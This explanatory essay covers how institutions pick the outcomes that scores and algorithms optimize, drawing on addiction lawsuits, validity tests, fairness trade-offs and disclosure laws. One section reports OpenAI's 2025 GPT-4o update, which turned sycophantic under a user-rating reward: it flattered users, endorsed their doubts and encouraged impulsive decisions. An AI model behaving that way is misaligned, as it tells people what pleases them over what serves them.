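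American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the judge told jurors to ignore the content of posts and videos. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that the woman's lawyers focused on features that prolong use, such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. They had to prove that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, not that it was the only cause. Meta blamed her difficult home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause.

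The verdict means that a jury can hold a company responsible for features that keep people watching. It doesn't make it unlawful to rank posts by predicted viewing time, which the jury did not have to decide. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), but both companies had said they would appeal. This was a test case for many similar claims, and other juries may see the evidence differently. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* that another trial of Meta began in August, with as much as $1 trillion at stake.

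In March, a New Mexico jury also ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but that case was about child exploitation laws and has less bearing on how companies choose their metrics.

### Chatbots and user ratings

Chatbot developers also combine several signals into a score, but they use it to train a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the process. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system rates them using weighted reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely.

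In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning too agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after starting to release it.

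OpenAI thinks that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the ratings probably contributed because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This is the company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it did not publish an experiment isolating the ratings' effect.

Before the release, some expert testers said the new model felt slightly off. But standard tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such concerns, even when the metrics look good.

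Asking users for their opinion doesn't guarantee a considered answer. A thumbs-up seems a better measure of what people want than a click because it is a deliberate opinion, but users usually give it straight away. Someone tempted to quit their job after an argument might prefer a response that praises their courage to one that asks about their savings, and might regret that preference a month later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

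In August 2025, OpenAI said in a post called *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks. It said it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do, and that it also looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are probably a better sign of well-being than long ones. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, and it won't if visits aren't worth the time. But people also open apps out of habit, and a chatbot that flatters its users may give them a reason to return.

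## Ways to test, widen or limit a target

OpenAI can see whether people return to ChatGPT, but it still has to find out whether they return because the chatbot helped them. Any measure that replaces another needs the same kind of check. An institution can test the new measure against better evidence and, if the measure falls short, add other outcomes or use the score for fewer decisions.

### Writing down what the score should measure

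In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should examine a model's validity before its fairness, because it is hard to tell whether a model treats people fairly if nobody is sure what it predicts. They sketch questions about the decision, target, inputs, population and expected benefits for a team to answer in writing before deciding whether to build anything.

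A team can test a target by first deciding what it would ask an oracle that could answer anything about the future. An agency that screens calls about child abuse might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The team then compares that ideal outcome with the ones in its records. One candidate is another call about the same child. The agency can observe this for every child, but calls are sometimes unfounded and harm often goes unreported. Coston and colleagues add that callers are more likely to report poor families and families of colour, whatever the real danger. Another candidate is removal from home, which the agency observes only for families it has investigated. The team has to say which children each outcome would mislabel.

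A team can also check whether its score predicts a related event that the agency doesn't control. Researchers did this for the Allegheny County tool and found that children with a high predicted risk of removal were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury. They concluded that foster placement is a reasonable proxy for harm. But a score that predicts injuries could still partly measure something else, such as how much contact a poor family has had with public services.

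Coston and colleagues avoided a yes-or-no checklist because a team working through a list of steps before release tends to assume that the release will go ahead. They suggest that agencies publish their answers and let an independent board review them. The proposal is a sketch, and no agency had tried it when the paper was published. A team that wants to go ahead can usually write plausible answers, so much would depend on whether the board could refuse approval.

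### Testing whether a score predicts the wrong thing

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test for scores that track an outcome they shouldn't. The developer names some permitted outcomes, such as grades, and a forbidden one, such as race. The test then has four steps:

1. Convert the score into a probability of each outcome separately, using records set aside for the purpose. A score built to predict grades becomes a forecast of race as well.
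2. Calculate the error of each forecast for each person. A common choice is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened.
3. Rank each person's errors from smallest to largest, and average the forbidden outcome's rank over everyone.
4. Shuffle the errors among the outcomes at random within each person's results, many times over, and count how often the forbidden outcome's average rank comes out at least as high as the real one.

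If that rarely happens, the score passes, because it predicts the permitted outcomes better than the forbidden one. Any other result is inconclusive, because the score may be tracking the forbidden outcome or the sample may be too small to tell.

Coston tried the test on a model that used LSAT scores and college grades to predict whether law students would earn above-median grades in their first year. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7 percent of students. It failed for race, which the data recorded only as white or non-white and which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent of students. A second version, which Coston trained to hide race, also failed, though it would have passed without the first step.

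The 91 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93 percent of the students were white. If a score had nothing to do with race, the first step would still turn it into a forecast that every student has a 93 percent chance of being white. The error of that forecast for each white student would be −ln(0.93), or 0.07, while a fifty-fifty forecast of above-median grades has an error of −ln(0.5), or 0.69. Race would therefore seem easier to predict than grades for almost every white student.

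The model's AU-ROC is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar exam and 0.63 for first-year grades. The model seems to separate white students from others better than it separates strong students from weak ones, although grades are harder to predict among enrolled students than they would be among all applicants.

A tool could pass this test by predicting re-arrest much better than it predicts race, and re-arrest could still be a poor measure of crime. When Coston tested COMPAS, the result was inconclusive for both race and being under 25. The score predicted whether a defendant was under 25 almost as well as it predicted re-arrest (AU-ROC of 0.69 versus 0.70). If a model can't pass even with plenty of data, Coston advises developers to reconsider the target and the task, and warns against adjusting the model until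 it passes.

### Adding more outcomes

A developer who finds one outcome too narrow can combine several into a composite, as the manufacturer of the health software did. However, Guerdan and colleagues found that a developer's coworkers may distrust a composite. Building one also requires records of every outcome it includes, and someone has to choose the weights.

The weights don't determine how much each outcome counts in practice. Suppose a university gives equal weight to grades and to a rating of how much each student helped others, and scales both to have a standard deviation of 1. Its forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with grades but only 0.2 with helpfulness. Forecasts vary less when the inputs reveal less, so the grade forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the helpfulness forecasts one of 0.2. If the two sets of forecasts are unrelated, the share of the variation in the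 combined score that comes from grades is

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.2²) = 90 percent

The university would admit nearly the same people as if it had predicted grades alone. That is a sensible response to weak evidence, since it can't select helpful people without knowing who they are. But telling applicants that helpfulness counts for half would mislead them, and the university might gain more from looking for better evidence of helpfulness than from adjusting the weights.

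The agency could instead show several scores side by side, as the Public Safety Assessment does for missed court dates, arrests and violent arrests. Nobody then has to fix the weights in advance. A judge can see that a defendant is likely to miss court but unlikely to hurt anyone, which a single number would hide. However, two judges may weigh the same scores differently. Extra scores can also cover only what institutions record, so a fourth score based on arrests would give the judge no information about the defendant's children.

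Sometimes a better measure exists but costs too much to collect for everyone. An institution can then collect it for a random sample. Suppose a health system converts its cost forecasts into estimates of need on a 100-point scale, and pays nurses to assess 1,000 of its 100,000 patients. The estimates for rural patients average 40, but the nurses' assessments of the 400 rural patients in the sample are on average 6 points higher than the estimates for the same people. The corrected figure for rural patients is

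40 + 6 = 46

If the individual gaps have a standard deviation of 20, the margin of error for the average gap in a sample of 400 is about 2 points (1.96 × 20 / √400). So a fairly small sample can be enough to detect that the software underestimates a group's needs on average, but not to identify which rural patients are worse off than they appear.

The sample has to be random, unlike the maths tutoring company's sample of reading scores. Coston and colleagues also repeat a warning that the second measure may have the same fault as the first. If the health system had checked its forecasts against recorded diagnoses, it would still have missed patients who rarely see a doctor. It would also have needed to repeat the check once the score was in use, because patients and doctors might have begun to respond to the score.

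### Asking people what they would give up

Somebody still has to decide how much one aim is worth in terms of another. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, propose asking people and then finding the policy that best fits their answers. Their example is a public defender's office that can afford free rides to court for some of its clients. The obvious plan is to rank clients by

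(chance of attending with a ride − chance without one) / cost of the ride

and work down the list until the money runs out. This gets the most people to court, but it favours those who live nearby, because their rides are cheap. In Santa Clara County, Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse than white clients. The researchers used the county's records and assumed that a ride costs $5 a mile and always gets the client to court. With a budget of $80,000, the plan would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client.

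Their method adds the second aim to the quantity that the office maximizes:

value = average benefit per client − λ × (sum of the gaps between each group's spending per client and the overall average)

λ is how much the office would give up for more equal spending. If the only benefit is attending court, a λ of 0.004 means the office values narrowing one group's spending gap by $1 as much as 4 attendances for every 1,000 clients. A computer can find the best plan within the budget in a second or two, even with 1,000 types of client. In simulations with a budget of $5 per client, one version of the method spent $3.36 less than average on Vietnamese clients when λ was zero, and $2.21 less when it was 0.004.

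Few people could state their own value of λ, but they can choose between results. The researchers polled 136 Americans about an imaginary place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse. Respondents saw how many people each plan would keep out of jail and how it would divide the rides. The vast majority would accept a less efficient plan to give Black clients more rides. On average, both Democrats and Republicans chose to give Black clients about half the rides, but opinions varied widely within each party.

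That disagreement makes the average awkward to use. An office that adopted it would follow a compromise that many respondents rejected. The poll also sampled the general public rather than the people who need the rides. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that some people will be unwilling to state a preference about race. An office could infer preferences from a series of choices between similar cases, but it would still have to decide whose choices count. American law may also forbid the office from using race to allocate rides, in which case it might have to use neighbourhood or income.

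Finding the best plan also requires knowing what effect a ride has, which a new programme can't learn from old records. In the simulations, the office ran an experiment to learn this, and its clients did better if it shifted rides during the experiment towards people who seemed to benefit than if it assigned rides at random throughout.

A fixed rule may be unable to deliver the compromise people want. If 100 rural clients have identical records, a fixed rule must give rides to all of them or none, while a lottery could give rides to 50. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) finds that some randomness can be essential for reaching the best trade-offs when the interests of different parties conflict. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) makes the related objection that, when resources are limited, formal fairness rules can lead to allocations that the people concerned don't want.

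All these methods choose only among the options they are given, so changing λ cannot add a new one. For example, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that the county might reduce jail time more simply by discouraging judges from issuing warrants over missed court dates.

### Relying on the score for less

An agency can keep an imperfect target and change the decisions that depend on it. For example, a court could stop using forecasts of missed court dates to decide who goes to jail, and use them to decide who gets a text message or a ride. If a forecast is wrong, the court then wastes 60 cents on a reminder rather than jailing someone who may lose their job as a result.

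Wang and colleagues argue that burdens such as detention need a stronger justification than opportunities such as a university place. They also set a higher standard when the consequences are severe or when people have no alternative. A defendant, for example, can't choose another court the way a job applicant can try another employer. Wang and colleagues admit that the line between opportunities and burdens is blurry. A caseworker may see an investigation as a way to offer a family help, while the parents fear losing their children.

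An institution can also use a score for one narrow question and leave the rest to people. A university might use predicted grades only to check that an applicant could cope with the work, which is the use of academic forecasts that the evidence best supports. It would then remove the forecast from the file before the committee reads it, because members might otherwise rely on it for the rest of their decision.

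Leaving other considerations to a person works only if that person has the time to hear them and the authority to act on them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a borrower who finds a mistake in their credit file. The borrower can explain it to a loan officer, but an automated application may have nowhere to put the explanation. An officer who must approve whatever the software recommends wouldn't help the borrower much more.

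When places are scarce, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, which picks at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard. This way, decision-makers don't have to pretend that a forecast can distinguish between people when it can't. The researchers think a partial lottery would be a poor way to set bail, where equal treatment matters more.

The remaining option is not to build the tool. Wang and colleagues offer a rubric of 27 questions, two to five on each of their seven criticisms of predictive optimization. Campaigners can put the questions to an agency, and developers can ask them about their own tools. Wang and colleagues argue that developers who can't answer satisfactorily should not be allowed to go ahead. This would reverse the usual arrangement, in which the public has to prove that a tool does harm.

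They illustrate the case for refusing with an imaginary American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score. Officials expect 15 percent fewer accidents among teenagers and 10 percent more licensed teenagers. But accidents are rare, so the developers train the model partly on speeding violations. Some families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores. Nobody can tell in advance when a teenager will be able to drive, whereas families could plan around the cruder age limit.

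Planners once proposed allocating donated kidneys by how long each patient would live after a transplant. The proposal failed partly because it would have given people with kidney disease less reason to look after themselves, since patients whose kidneys stopped working young would have had a better chance of a transplant. Many patients seem unlikely to have responded that way, so this reason for refusal is less convincing than the ones in the driving example.

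An institution that refuses a tool keeps making the decision with its existing method. Wang and colleagues concede that a flawed system may be legitimate if every available alternative would also cause serious harm, so the choice depends partly on how good the existing method is.

### The case for one explicit target

American housing authorities have too few rent vouchers for everyone who needs one, so many rank applicants by categories that officials have chosen. Johnson and Zhang (2019), in *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy*, found that authorities tend to put veterans ahead of households that spend more than 30 percent of their income on rent, although helping those households is arguably closer to the programme's purpose. They call this a "transparency paradox", because anyone can see which groups come first but not why.

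Politically influential groups may get themselves onto the list, while unpopular ones stay off it. If an authority instead ranked people by their risk of homelessness, it would have to state that aim, and it might reach people with addictions whom the listed categories omit.

People also have to prove that they belong to a category. Officials who worry about false claims set up demanding procedures, and some eligible people lack the time or knowledge to complete them. Johnson and Zhang found this among parents trying to get school districts to certify that a child has a disability. A model that draws on existing records could spare families some of that work. In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022), they argue that researchers should compare algorithms with the rules they would replace, since social programmes rarely let individual officials decide cases as they see fit.

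This is good evidence that rules made by deliberation can drift away from a programme's purpose. Showing that a risk score would allocate vouchers better would require a separate test, including of whether the people at highest risk gain most from a voucher. *Hierarchies in the Decentralized Welfare State* (Zhang and Johnson, 2023), an analysis of 1,398 local policies, adds a further complication. It found that many authorities avoid fine distinctions between applicants, and that those that do set priorities often favour people with formal ties to the local community.

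Rewarding veterans or looking after local residents may be an aim in its own right, and Liu and colleagues describe the categories in these rules as a loose mix of values that sometimes compete. But an authority that holds those aims should be willing to state them. In Nevada, legislators had written graduation into the law, so critics could object that hungry pupils matter too. That objection would have been harder to make against a vaguer law.

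Wang and colleagues respond with the example of early COVID-19 vaccine distribution in the United States, which used categories such as age and occupation. Health workers were among the first to get vaccines because they were at high risk and also because they had put themselves in danger for others. A ranking by predicted risk of death would have ignored the second reason. People could argue about the categories and work out roughly when their turn would come, which they could not have done with a complicated model. An agency can also test whether its categories work.

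An agency can combine the two approaches by stating the outcome it wants, using forecasts to find out which facts about people matter most, and then publishing a short rule based on those facts. Simple formulas that people can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning, so the agency need not lose much accuracy. The public could then debate both the target and the criteria.

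### What the law requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes close to requiring developers to explain their target. Its list of high-risk uses includes university admission, hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. Developers of systems for these uses must document the system's intended purpose, what they designed it to optimize for, and the reasons and assumptions behind their main design choices. They must also examine their assumptions about what the data measure, such as the assumption that medical bills represent illness.

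Regulators can demand the full documentation, while the public generally gets a shorter entry in a database. The Act doesn't say how closely the target must match the purpose. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed above. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime.

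American states require less. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations require businesses to notify people before using software in place of human judgement for important decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs. The notice must give the specific purpose, the type of output and how the business uses it. A lender would reveal its target if it described the output as "the chance of missing a payment within two years", but would reveal very little if it called it "a suitability score". Courts and public universities don't have to give these notices, because the regulations apply to businesses.

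Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, required developers to tell their customers a high-risk system's purpose, its intended outputs and how they had evaluated it. In 2025 legislators postponed the law's start to June 2026, amid pressure to narrow it. A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets the attorney general demand a description of a system's purpose and outputs, and the metrics its developer uses to judge performance, but only after receiving a complaint.
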